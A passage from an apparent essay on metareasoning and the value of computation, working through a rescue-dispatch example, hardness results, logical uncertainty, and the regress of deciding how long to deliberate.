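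The theorem does not justify deliberating forever. Skyrms points out that if free information were always available and the decision could always wait, an agent who always took the information would never act. This strategy is useless even though each step looks harmless. He concludes that we have to evaluate a deliberation strategy as a whole, including the chance that it ends without a decision.

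### The formula

*Metareasoning* is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. Its standard formula adds a cost to Good's comparison. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz developed a version in the late 1980s, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald another in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). In its simplest form,

value of computation = E[maxₐ Q′(a)] − maxₐ Q(a) − C.

Here Q(a) is the agent's current estimate of the value of act a, Q′(a) is her estimate after the computation, E is the probability-weighted average over the computation's possible results, and C is the cost. The first term is the value she expects from choosing after the computation, whichever act she then chooses. The middle term is the value she expects from the default action.

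The earlier expression V(r) − V(d) − C contained the recommended act r, which the agent cannot know in advance. The new formula replaces it with an average over all the acts the computation might recommend, so the agent has every term before it starts the computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits James Matheson with noticing in 1968 that decision theory could treat computations this way. I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea that year as a way to control a chess program's search.

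Suppose the dispatch program has one free rescue crew and two accidents. Act A sends the crew to a house fire, where it would save 3.0 lives on average. Act B sends it to an overturned coach, where it would save either 4 lives or 2, depending on how the wreck is lying. The probability of saving 4 is 0.3, so B would save 2.6 lives on average, and the default action is A. The program could take a minute to work out the position of the wreck from reports already in its memory. The delay would reduce the number of lives saved by 0.1 on average, wherever the crew then went.

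| Result of the computation | Probability | Act chosen | Value before the cost of delay | Net change from acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is worth 4 | 0.3 | B | 4.0 | +0.9 |
| B is worth 2 | 0.7 | A | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | 3.3 | +0.2 |

Choosing after the computation has an expected value of 3.3 lives, compared with 3.0 for choosing immediately. The computation takes a minute, and that delay loses 0.1 lives, so the value of the computation is 3.3 − 3.0 − 0.1 = 0.2 lives. In 70 per cent of cases, the computation doesn't change the choice, and the delay still loses 0.1 lives. The program can't identify those cases beforehand, but it can calculate that the computation is worth doing on average.

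Over a thousand such calls, a service that always computed would gain 270 lives on the 300 calls where the crew changed direction and lose 70 on the other 700. If it could identify those 300 calls in advance and compute only on them, it would save the 70 lives as well. The handicap described in Premise 3 therefore removes only about a quarter of the benefit here.

If p is the probability that B is worth 4, then while A is the default, the computation gains one life with probability p and always loses 0.1, so it is worth doing when p is above 0.1. Once p passes 0.5, B has the higher average and becomes the default. The computation then gains one life if it reveals that B is worth only 2, which has probability 1 − p. It is therefore worth doing when p is between 0.1 and 0.9, and most worth doing at 0.5, where it is least certain which act is better.

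The example also assumes that the computation is never wrong. If it were right only 80 per cent of the time, whether B was worth 2 or 4, it would usually send the crew to the coach when B was worth 4, but it would sometimes send them there when B was worth 2. The benefit would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, just enough to offset the delay, so a less accurate computation would not be worth the minute it took.

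Subtracting a single cost also works only if delay harms both acts equally. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* calls a problem *separable* when its total value splits into the value of the decision and the cost of computing. Suppose instead that the coach is filling with smoke, and a minute's wait reduces the number of lives B would save by 1.5. Even if B would have been worth 4, it is worth only 2.5 by the time the program finishes, which is less than the 2.9 still available from A. The computation is then worthless, whatever its result. To account for this, the agent can calculate the first term using the values the acts will have after the delay.

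### Where the probabilities come from

The 0.3 in the example could come from the service's logs, if the same calculation had favoured the coach in 300 of 1,000 similar accidents. Researchers often summarise such records in a *performance profile*, a curve showing how much a method's answer tends to improve with the time spent on it. Horvitz and colleagues suggested in *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989) that programs could learn such knowledge with experience and refine it by analysing old runs when no decision was pressing.

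An average over all past cases ignores what is known about the present one. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, note that more sophisticated systems adjust the prediction to features of the particular problem. For example, the logs might show that the calculation favoured the coach in 45 per cent of accidents on steep roads and 5 per cent of those on flat ones. The program should then run the calculation for accidents on steep roads and send the crew to the fire at once for those on flat roads. If it used the overall average, it would run the calculation for both.

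An agent can also use partial results to judge whether further computation is worthwhile. Horvitz's dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, describes Protos, a program he built that used its progress on a problem to decide when to stop computing and act. In the dispatch case, 20 seconds' work might lower the probability that B is worth 4 from 0.3 to 0.05. Computing for the remaining 40 seconds would then lose about 0.07 lives and save 0.05 on average, so the program should stop there, even though spending the whole minute was a sensible plan at the start.

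Sometimes the agent can get the probabilities directly from a model of the computation. In the main example that Hay and colleagues use, every act either succeeds or fails, with a frequency the agent does not know, and a computation is one simulated trial of one act. If all frequencies are equally likely at the start, then after s successes in n trials of an act, its estimated chance of success is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the probability that the next simulated trial will succeed. After three successes and one failure, the estimate is 4/6. A success on the next trial would raise it to 5/7 and a failure would lower it to 4/7, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 4/6. So before she runs the trial, the agent knows which estimates she might end up with and how likely each one is.

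All these sources require some work of their own, though in the logs' case most of it happens before the emergency.

### Looking one computation ahead

The formula is simplest to apply to one computation at a time. The agent estimates what she would gain by doing a computation and then acting at once, and she stops when no available computation is worth doing by this estimate. This *myopic* estimate suits the dispatcher, whose minute of calculation settles the matter, but it can fail badly when changing the agent's mind would take several computations.

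Suppose B is worth 4 lives if both the coach's doors are clear and the bridge will carry the crew's vehicle, and 2 otherwise. Each condition holds independently with probability 0.4, and the program can check either one in half a minute, with an expected loss of 0.05 lives. Learning that one condition holds raises B's average to 2.8, which is still below A's 3.0. Neither computation could change the choice by itself, so each has a myopic value of −0.05, and the program sends the crew to the fire.

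The program does better with a longer plan, in which it checks the doors first and goes on to the bridge only if they are clear. With probability 0.16, both conditions hold and it gains a life by choosing B. The expected cost is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.07, so the plan is worth 0.16 − 0.07 = 0.09 lives. Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of a computation covers such plans. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it as the expected improvement from doing the computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

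Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy computes, the best possible policy does too, so the myopic policy may stop too early but never too late. In their test with 25 acts and simulated trials, reducing the penalty for each trial soon stopped helping the myopic policy, because it quickly reached a point where no single trial could change its choice. This can easily happen. If one act has a known success rate of 0.8 and another has an estimated rate of 4/6, the second needs five successes in a row to overtake the first. The chance of that is about 22 per cent, which may well justify the trials if the penalty is small, but the myopic value of each trial is still just minus the penalty.

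An agent that looks further ahead might instead keep thinking after it is no longer worthwhile. The *value of perfect information* is what the agent would gain, on average, by learning the true value of every act without losing anything in the process. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most this value divided by the value lost in performing each one. In the original dispatch case, perfect information would be worth 0.3 lives and each minute of calculation loses 0.1, so the best policy would use at most three one-minute calculations on average, even if the program had many to choose from.

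The limit holds only on average. Hay and colleagues give an example with one act that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. Simulated successes and failures of the second act cancel out, so after five of each the agent is exactly as uncertain as at the start. If trials take little enough effort to be worth starting, they are still worth continuing at that point. Suppose she stops when successes and failures differ by two. The chance that two trials return her to the starting point works out at 4/9 (the paper gives 1/3), so the chance that she is still going after 20 trials is about three in ten thousand. On such a run she may put more effort into deciding than the decision is worth, even though she made no mistake. Premise 1 is therefore false in her case if it is about actual costs and benefits.

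### Choosing what to compute can be harder than computing it

The most serious objection to this approach is that choosing the best computations may itself be intractable, and sometimes harder than the agent's original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this for three kinds of metareasoning in which the agent must decide how to use a fixed amount of time or effort.

In one problem that Conitzer and Sandholm study, an agent must divide its time between several tasks. Their example is a newspaper company that has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It already has a usable route for each, and might find better ones with an *anytime algorithm*, which can stop at any moment and give its best answer so far. The company knows each city's performance profile, which is how much it would save there for any amount of computing time. In five hours it can save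 at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. If it had six hours, it should spend them all on the third city and save 4. The general problem is to decide whether the agent can divide N steps of deliberation so that its total performance is at least K. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this is NP-complete, even when each performance profile is continuous and made up of straight lines.

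A second kind of problem is choosing which of several acts to evaluate. A robot can dig at one of three sites, which may contain gold, silver and copper respectively, and it has time to test only some of them. With five units of time, it should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, which is the only thing that could be better. Otherwise it should test for copper. Conitzer and Sandholm ask whether an optimal policy within the time limit can begin by evaluating a given act. They proved that this problem is NP-hard even if every act needs at most one step of evaluation, that step has only two possible results, and all the final values are −1, 0 or 1. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing which acts to evaluate, since evaluating any one of them is trivial in this case.

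The last result, which they consider the most significant, is about choosing tests to find out what state the world is in. A robot at the edge of a floor sees a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains 2 units by descending a staircase and 1 by jumping a hole, but any mistake destroys it, so it walks away unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object makes a sound, and whether it can walk round the gap. With time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because neither of the others could make it certain. With time for two, it should drop the object first. That test has no value by itself, but starting with it gives an expected utility of 5/12, against 1/3 for starting with either of the others. Deciding whether any policy with at most N tests reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard even if the state of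 the world fixes the result of every test, and PSPACE-hard in general.

These are worst-case results, and some of the hard cases are unlikely to arise in practice. The newspaper company could try all 45,451 ways of dividing five hours among three cities in whole minutes. Conitzer and Sandholm also note that the company's problem becomes tractable if extra time always brings diminishing returns, though many algorithms have a setup phase during which nothing improves. Their theorems cover deliberation with a fixed limit, and they leave open how hard the problem is when deliberation carries a penalty instead, as it does in the formula.

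For one kind of planning under uncertainty, *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that deciding optimally whether to keep planning takes at most polynomially more time than running the planner. The paper nevertheless calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". The extra time is still too large to ignore, and the agent needs to know how the planner's answers will change as it runs. Without that knowledge, the agent may have to simulate the planner, which would defeat the purpose. The theorem does not remove this need for knowledge, which is a form of premise 3.

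### Cheap approximations

Conitzer and Sandholm say they do not intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. The results concern the *best* use of limited deliberation, whereas premise 1 requires only that a computation be worth doing. An agent can often tell whether to compute at all with two quick tests.

The myopic estimate tests whether a single computation has a positive value by itself. If it does, Hay and colleagues proved that stopping now would be a mistake. A second test uses the value of perfect information. If learning everything would be worth less than what is lost by doing one more computation, no computation is worth doing. In the dispatch case with p = 0.3, the minute's calculation is worth doing by the first test. With p = 0.05, perfect information would be worth only 0.05 lives, so the second test rules the calculation out. Neither test settles the case of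 the doors and the bridge, where no single computation is worth doing by itself but perfect information would be worth 0.16. There the agent has to plan further ahead or risk a mistake.

Hay and colleagues offer a compromise for such cases, called the *blinkered* policy. It considers any number of further computations, provided they all concern the same act, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of acts. It would solve the problem of the coach, because the doors and the bridge both bear on B. It cannot consider plans that mix computations about different acts, such as the robot's plan to test for silver and then for gold. In the test with 25 acts, it clearly did better than the myopic policy and the other methods they tried.

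The researchers also tried a rougher method on the board game Go. Their program had no probabilities for what its simulated games would show, so it used an upper limit on how much further simulation could help, and stopped when that limit fell below a fixed threshold. It saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with a nominal 10,000 simulations a move, it won 64 per cent of games against a standard method of choosing simulations. An upper limit can be far above the true value, so a program that relies on it may simulate for too long. The researchers also had to find a good threshold by experiment, which is easier in a game that a computer can replay many times than in a rescue service.

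Approximations are tolerable partly because the agent only has to decide whether to compute. In the dispatch case, any estimate of p between 0.1 and 0.9 leads the program to compute, so if the true figure is 0.3, estimates of 0.2 and 0.6 produce the same decision. Mistakes are most likely when the true probability is close to 0.1, but those mistakes do little harm. If p is really 0.09 and the program computes anyway, it loses 0.01 lives on average. The harmful mistakes come from estimates that are badly wrong. If a program used a figure of 0.05 from logs of minor collisions when the correct figure for coaches was 0.3, it would never take the minute to compute and would lose an average of 0.2 lives per call.

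## Why a perfectly coherent agent would never calculate

The formula for the value of computation treats the result of a calculation as something that could turn out in several ways, like the result of an observation. Schwarz gives a reason to doubt this. An agent is *coherent* if her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. If calculating has any downside, Schwarz argues, decision theory seems to imply that such an agent should never calculate expected utilities, however much is at stake.

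### Left, Right and Calculate

An agent at a fork in the road can go Left, go Right, or Calculate. If she chooses Calculate, she works out the expected utilities of Left and Right and takes the road with the higher one, or Left if they are equal. How good each road is depends on whether the world is Bright or Dark. Suppose she has these probabilities and utilities.

| | Bright (probability 0.5) | Dark (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
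|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Right | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The expected utility of each road is the average of its utilities in Bright and Dark, weighted by their probabilities.
2. Taking a road after calculating leads to the same outcomes as taking it directly, except that each is worse by the cost of the calculation, which is 1 here.
3. Whether Calculate leads to Left or to Right is independent of whether the world is Bright or Dark.
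4. So the expected utility of Calculate is a weighted average of those of Left and Right, minus the cost.

If q is the probability that Calculate leads to Left, Calculate is worth 9q + 7(1 − q). This is at most 9, and going Left directly is worth 10. The result does not depend on these particular numbers, because a weighted average is never higher than the highest number in it. Taking one of the two roads directly therefore always beats Calculate by at least the value lost by calculating.

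The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Suppose the agent could instead climb a hill, also losing 1 unit of utility, and see whether the world is Bright or Dark. She would then go Left if it was Bright and Right if it was Dark, so climbing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 12 − 1 = 12. The climb is worthwhile because what she sees from the top depends on the state of the world, whereas the result of her calculation depends only on her own probabilities and utilities, which are the same in both states. Schwarz allows that premise 3 may have exceptions, but thinks they would be highly unusual.

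The advice to go Left directly is odd because the agent can follow it only if she already knows that Left is better, which is what she was going to calculate. If she tossed a coin, she would get 9 on average, the same as from calculating. If Right were worth only 2, the coin would give her 6 on average, while calculating would still give her 9. Calculating can therefore be much better than guessing, even though it is always worse than going straight to the better option.

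### Comparing ways of choosing

Schwarz considers two responses. One is that Calculate does not belong on the same list as Left and Right, because they are acts and calculating is a way of choosing between acts. We should instead compare it with other ways of choosing, such as trusting one's instinct or picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the agent's instinct is right 80 per cent of the time and takes no effort to follow. With the roads worth 10 and 8, instinct gives her 9.6 on average and calculating gives her 9, so she should trust her instinct. If Right were worth 2, instinct would give her only 8.4, and she should calculate. This fits the common-sense view that calculating is sometimes worth the trouble.

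Schwarz doubts that the agent has to choose a way of choosing before she can go Left. If she did, she would also have to choose a way of making that choice, and so on without end. If the series can stop at some level, he asks, why can't it stop one level earlier, with the agent simply going Left? Habit or instinct may explain why she went Left, but something similar would also explain why she started calculating. He is not convinced by the response, but he doesn't rule out that someone could rescue it.

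A coherent agent also cannot apply the figure of 80 per cent to her own instinct at this fork, though an observer who had watched her at many forks could. She can feel which way her instinct points and knows which road has the higher expected utility, so her probability that her instinct is right this time must be 0 or 1. She can compare ways of choosing as the response suggests only if she can be unsure about something that her own beliefs already settle.

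### An agent who already knows the answer

The other response is that a coherent agent has nothing to calculate, because she already knows everything that follows from what she knows. This idealisation is called *logical omniscience*, and the laws of probability require it. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so an agent who is certain of A must be certain of all its consequences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth and follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be equally sure of both. If it is false, she must give it a probability of 0.

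The agent at the fork knows her probabilities, her utilities and the rule that Calculate follows. Together these imply that Calculate leads to Left, so q is 1, and she would give up 1 to learn something she already knew.

Premise 3 also holds for the dispatch program's calculation of how the wreck is lying. The answer follows from reports already in the program's memory, so a coherent program would give the correct answer a probability of 1, and an event with a probability of 1 is independent of every other event. The calculation looked like an obvious exception because its result seems to depend on the state of the world in the same way as the view from the hill.

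Schwarz concludes that perfect Bayesian agents, who are coherent and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, "never calculate anything". An agent with a use for calculation must either be ignorant of her own probabilities and utilities or be incoherent. Ignorance is an unpromising explanation, because she would have nothing to calculate with, and people who need to calculate are often quite clear about what they believe and want. But if she is instead incoherent, maximising expected utility is no longer obviously the right standard for her, so we cannot assume that she should calculate exactly when doing so would maximise expected utility.

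This threatens the idea of a justified expectation. The formula averages over the possible results of a computation, but a coherent agent already gives one result all the probability. Computing therefore never changes her estimates, and the formula always gives −C. The dispatch program's expected gain of 0.2 lives came from giving a probability of 0.3 to a claim that its own reports either proved or refuted. The service's logs would not help a coherent program, because it would already know the answer in this case and would not need the frequency from earlier ones.

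A perfectly coherent agent has nothing left to find out by calculating, but a limited agent, such as a real dispatcher, does. If she copied the coherent agent and stopped calculating, she would only be acting in ignorance. The standard theory therefore leaves out what makes calculation useful. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) makes a similar complaint about how the theory handles bets on remote digits of π and planning problems that are too hard to solve. It adds that logical omniscience leads to contradictions when the agent's environment can contain descriptions of the agent.

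### Allowing uncertainty about logic

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from information one already has. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its standard form, raised the problem in 1967. A person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to improve the theory on this point would lead to paradox, but said he could not prove it.

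I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. His idea of dynamic probability, which can change through thinking alone, applies well to a game like chess. The rules determine whether White can force a win from a given position, so a coherent agent would give a forced win a probability of 0 or 1. A player who has thought for a minute might reasonably give it 0.6, and then 0.8 after another minute. Such changes allow Good's theorem to cover thinking as well as gathering evidence, but the idea does not explain why the first figure should be 0.6 or how far another minute is likely to move it.

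*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) starts from Savage's bet on π. Hacking proposes, roughly, that the laws of probability should bind a person only as far as she knows the logical connections involved. One of the usual defences of those laws is the *Dutch book* argument, which shows that an incoherent person will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But suppose a woman pays 10 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if some remote digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 3, the ticket was bound to lose. Neither she nor a bookmaker who knows no more than she does could have seen this, so the certain loss does not show that she was foolish to buy it.

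On this view, the dispatch program can give one result of its own calculation a probability of either 0.3 or 0.03 without being irrational. With 0.3, the minute's work is worth 0.2 lives, but with 0.03 it loses 0.07. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this problem in general form. If the laws of probability are relaxed until someone has proved the relevant implication, as some proposals suggest, it remains open what the probabilities should be before then.

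### Reading the uncertainty off the agent's choices

*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) describes an agent who must choose between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1, and otherwise contains $200. Suppose the digit is not a 1. The standard theory then treats the box as certain to contain $200, because no world in which the digit is a 1 can be consistently described. To represent the agent's doubt, we need to include such a world, which philosophers call an *impossible world*.

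If we allow impossible worlds, we can give the calculation an expected value again. If the agent thinks each of the ten digits is equally likely, the box is worth $180 to her on average, so she should take it if she doesn't calculate. If she worked out the digit first, she would take the box nine times in ten and the $100 otherwise, for an average of $190. Working it out is therefore worth $10, minus whatever it costs her. But this assumes that the digits are equally likely, which doesn't follow from allowing impossible worlds.

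Lipman infers which impossible worlds to include from the agent's choices, because he does not want modellers to add them at will. Some would be very strange, such as one in which 200 times 1 is not 200. The usual theory also depends on what an agent would prefer after learning any given fact, and it is hard to see what she should prefer after learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a. If she takes the $100, he infers that she thinks the box might be empty. If two logically equivalent pieces of information lead her to choose differently, he adds a world in which one is true and the other false. He proves that, under fairly weak conditions, her choices are those of someone maximising expected utility over this larger set of worlds.

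This partly answers Schwarz's worry about incoherent agents by showing that we can describe an agent without logical omniscience as maximising expected utility. It does not show that she ought to choose as she does. The description also comes too late to help her decide whether to think, because Lipman starts from the preferences she has *after* whatever thinking she does. Lipman also assumes that the modeller knows how she would respond to each piece of information, but does not assume that she knows this herself.

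Lipman's conditions also exclude agents with a fixed amount of time for computing. Suppose the dispatch program has one minute, which is enough to work out the wreck's position from the reports or the cutting gear needed from the position, but not both. Lipman's conditions imply that if an agent can work out the position from the reports, and the gear from the position, then it can work out the gear from the reports. He points out this limitation himself, and leaves accounting for the resources that computation uses as a possible extension of the model.

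### Prices for unproved claims

Garrabrant and colleagues say more about which probabilities a limited reasoner should have. They imagine a market in mathematical claims, where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the price of each share, and that price is its probability for the claim. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps producing proofs. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

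For example, suppose the reasoner kept pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold a share in each claim would make an average of 40 cents a share, and her profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore bring its price down to about 10 cents for large n, assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits. It reaches this price long before it could compute the digits.

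Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion and prove that its probabilities become coherent in the limit. The algorithm also learns to give its future probabilities more weight than its present ones. This is close to what Skyrms needed in order to extend Good's theorem to thinking, so logical induction models an agent who is unsure about logic and can reasonably expect to benefit from further thought.

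These guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues say the known bounds on how quickly the probabilities improve are poor. One could change all the prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor, so the criterion places no limit on how wrong the probabilities may be today, when the ambulance has to leave. The researchers also say that their algorithm does not make decisions or "think about what to think about". It would not choose between working out the position of the wreck and proving something about prime numbers.

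### Choosing among costly algorithms

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) model the decision about computing as a choice among Turing machines, which are in effect programs. The agent picks the machine with the highest expected utility, and its output determines her act. Her utility depends on both the act and the machine's *complexity*, which can stand for its running time, its memory use, or the difficulty of finding it.

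In Halpern and Pass's main example, an agent is given a number and must say whether it is prime. She gains $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 if she passes. Leaving aside the effort of computing, she should answer whenever she is more than 50.05 per cent sure. If the number was picked at random from a large range, she can just answer "not prime", since most large numbers are not. A perfect test for primes would then be worth little to her. If primes and non-primes are equally likely and she has no good test, she should probably pass, and a fast and reliable test would be worth a great deal. Halpern and Pass call the amount a test is worth to her the *value of computational information*.

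Another of their examples shows why they need a new term. A safe contains a secret number worth $1 million to the agent, and its combination is a string of 40 zeros and ones. Learning the first 20 digits gives her no information about the secret number, so the usual measure assigns it no value. But she then has to try at most about a million combinations instead of about a trillion, so she may be able to open the safe.

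The model also plausibly explains why people stick with what they have. When Harvard offered its professors a new health plan, new staff chose it much more often than older staff who already had a plan did. Halpern and Pass, following a suggestion by the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser, point out that someone fairly happy with her present plan can rationally decide that analysing the alternatives is not worth the effort. Her present plan is the default action, and she knows from experience roughly how good it is.

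In reply to a reader's question about this work, Schwarz calls it a version of the response that compares ways of choosing, and doubts that it addresses the central problem. The primality example shows why. For any particular number, the best machine prints the right answer without testing the number, just as the best option at the fork is to go Left without calculating. The agent cannot pick this machine because she does not know which answer is right. Halpern and Pass represent her doubt with impossible worlds, in which a number that is not prime counts as prime. Their recommendation to test the number or pass depends on the probabilities she gives these worlds.

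Halpern and Pass assume that the agent already has these probabilities, including for claims such as "this machine will halt in 10,000 steps" or "its output solves my problem". They acknowledge that calculating such probabilities also takes computation, and suggest letting the machines do it, perhaps by starting with a set of possible probabilities and narrowing it down. It would then be unclear what counts as an optimal choice, because an act can be best under some of the probabilities and not others. They raise the same difficulty in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), where they imagine also counting the effort of thinking of alternatives against the agent, as when a chess player looks for interesting lines of play.

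*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) reviews this approach alongside an older one that limits how much the agent can compute but assigns no disutility to computing. The older approach usually models her as a machine with a small fixed memory. Such a limit can explain why she doesn't compute more, but she can't use it to judge whether the next step is worth taking.

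Of these models, only Halpern and Pass's gives an agent a definite answer about what a particular calculation is worth to her now, and she has to supply the probabilities first. An ambulance service can take these probabilities from its logs. Hacking's proposal explains why the service may use them even though the right answer already follows from the reports. An agent without such records has to start with a rough guess or calculate further to improve it.

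## The regress of deciding how to decide

An agent can calculate further to improve her guess about what a calculation is worth, but then she needs some idea of what that further calculation is worth, and so on. Stated precisely, this regress is an argument that no choice is ever justified.

1. A choice is justified only if the agent has first made a justified choice about how much to deliberate over it.
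2. Every choice about how much to deliberate is a further choice, separate from the one it concerns.
3. An agent can make only finitely many choices before she acts.

By the first two premises, each justified choice needs another before it, and so on without end, which the third premise rules out. Even if the agent had time for the whole series, she would have nowhere to begin, because any choice she started with would need an earlier one. She would have time if, for example, the last choice took a minute and each earlier one took half as long as the choice it concerned, since the whole series would then fit into two minutes.

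Pulling a drowning child out of a river without stopping to think is clearly justified, so at least one premise is false. The proposals for ending the regress differ over which premise to reject.

### Satisficing and the best procedure

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that theories of choice should describe people with limited information, time and computing power. The study of *bounded rationality* grew out of this idea. In Simon's model, a person sets an *aspiration level*, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches the level. Simon called this *satisficing*. Someone who sells her house to the first buyer to offer £200,000 doesn't have to estimate what later buyers might pay. With experience, the level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are scarce.

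A satisficing agent knows when to stop, but the result depends heavily on its aspiration level. In the earlier example, sending the crew to the house fire would save 3.0 lives on average. With an aspiration level of 2.9 lives, the rescue program sends the crew at once, but with a level of 3.5 it keeps looking for something better. If the program has to calculate the best level, the regress starts again. Taking the level from habit avoids the regress, but the habit may be a bad one. Simon's account of how the level changes explains why people stop, and it gives them some reason to trust the level when their earlier choices resembled the present one.

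According to *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, the regress arises when models of rational choice include cognitive limits. The paper reviews two kinds of reply. The first weakens the norms of rationality. The second judges an act by the deliberation that produced it, so sending the crew to the fire can be rational even if a better act was available. This still leaves open what makes the deliberation itself rational, including how long it should last.

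Some economists instead assumed that a limited agent chooses the best decision procedure, allowing for the effort each one takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, explains why this looks inconsistent. If an agent chooses acts imperfectly because choosing better takes too much effort, she should choose procedures imperfectly for the same reason. A model in which she chooses the best procedure for choosing procedures has the same difficulty. Lipman notes that economists had long recognised this regress, citing 1975 work by Sidney Winter. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser also wrote about it in 1988, and Lipman describes their approach and conclusions as quite different from his.

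### The rescue program, one level up

In the original example, the overturned coach had a 0.3 chance of being worth 4 lives rather than 2, and the minute needed to find out lost 0.1 lives. Now suppose the program is unsure of that chance, which is 0.3 if the coach rolled down a slope and 0.02 if it tipped over on flat ground. The two are equally likely, and the program could find out which happened by checking the reports in its memory. The table shows the net gain in lives compared with sending the crew to the fire immediately, before subtracting any lives lost during the check.

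| Chance that the coach is worth 4 | Probability | Compute straight away | Find out the chance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.20 (computes) |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 0 (goes to the fire) |
| Average | | +0.06 | +0.10 |

Finding out the chance first raises the average gain from 0.06 to 0.10 lives. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from accidents on flat ground, where the program avoids a calculation that is rarely useful. The check is therefore worth making only if it loses less than 0.04 lives. If delay loses lives at the same rate as before, the check must take less than 24 seconds.

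It may also be uncertain whether the check will work. Suppose the check takes 12 seconds, which loses 0.02 lives, and the reports describe the ground in only half of all accidents. The check then adds 0.04 lives half the time, or 0.02 on average, which equals the loss from the delay. A quick search for the word "slope" or "flat" would show whether the reports describe the ground. If they do, the program runs the check for a net gain of 0.02 lives. Otherwise, it starts the minute's calculation. The search adds 0.01 lives on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 6 seconds.

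### Whether the gains shrink

The gain does not always shrink from one level to the next, so an agent who stops after a level or two cannot assume that she is missing little. In the example, the calculation has a net gain of 0.06 lives, the check 0, and the search 0.01 before its cost. The gain can also rise from the first level to the second. If the two possible chances were 0.2 and 0, computing straight away would gain nothing on average, but finding out the chance first would gain 0.05 lives.

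Perfect information about the coach would be worth 0.16 lives, and computing straight away already gains 0.06 of that, so all the higher levels together can add at most 0.10 to the value of the best plan. At most ten of them can therefore add 0.01 or more each. But this limit doesn't identify which levels those are, and a check that adds nothing alone may become useful when combined with a search.

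The value of each check is also limited. Suppose the agent can learn from a check only whether to take some further step, and that an unnecessary step does no harm beyond the time it takes. The check is then worth at most the lives lost in that time, because she could skip the check and take the step. A check on the minute's calculation is never worth more than 0.1 lives, and a search that bears only on the 12-second check is never worth more than 0.02.

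This ceiling is useful to a limited agent because she often knows how long a step will take even when she doesn't know what it will show. If a check would take as long as the step it concerns, she should not make it. If a step takes only an instant, she can do it without asking whether it is worthwhile and lose at most that instant. The ceiling doesn't help when each check is only slightly quicker than the step it concerns.

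### Whether the regress does any harm

The philosopher Holly Smith (1991) asked in *Deciding How to Decide* whether there is a regress problem at all. Some endless series are harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on, but nobody has to establish the later claims before the first. The series of choices about deliberation is a problem because the first premise requires the agent to make each one before the choice it concerns.

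We could drop that requirement and say that a regress of justification need not be a regress of mental acts. Peter Klein's *infinitism* is a similar view in the theory of knowledge. *Infinitism and epistemic normativity* (Podlaskowski and Smith, 2009) describes it as the view that a belief is provisionally justified when an infinite, non-repeating chain of reasons supports it. Applied to deliberation, this would mean that a dispatcher needs a good reason for not checking further, a good reason for relying on that reason, and so on, but need not have gone through them all.

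This assumes that there are reasons at every level, and the ceiling on the value of a check shows how there could be. Suppose the dispatcher knows that checking her 12-second check would take at least 12 seconds, and that each higher check would take at least as long as the one below it. Then none of these higher checks is worth making. She has a reason at every level, and she can grasp all of these reasons in one thought, much as a single proof can cover every whole number.

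If she doesn't know any such general fact, the reasons may exist without her being able to tell. Two dispatchers could stop at the same point, equally confident, even though only one has a chain of good reasons for stopping. The view explains how stopping could be justified without infinitely many thoughts, but it does little to help someone who doesn't know whether to stop.

### Putting every option on one list

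Lipman's solution is to model an agent whose list of options already includes every way of deliberating. His example resembles the one about the box and √2, except that a complicated formula determines what the person gets if she turns down the $100. Besides accepting or refusing the money, she could try to compute the formula or look for an approximation. She may be unsure whether her calculator can handle the formula, which gives her further options, such as buying a book of algorithms.

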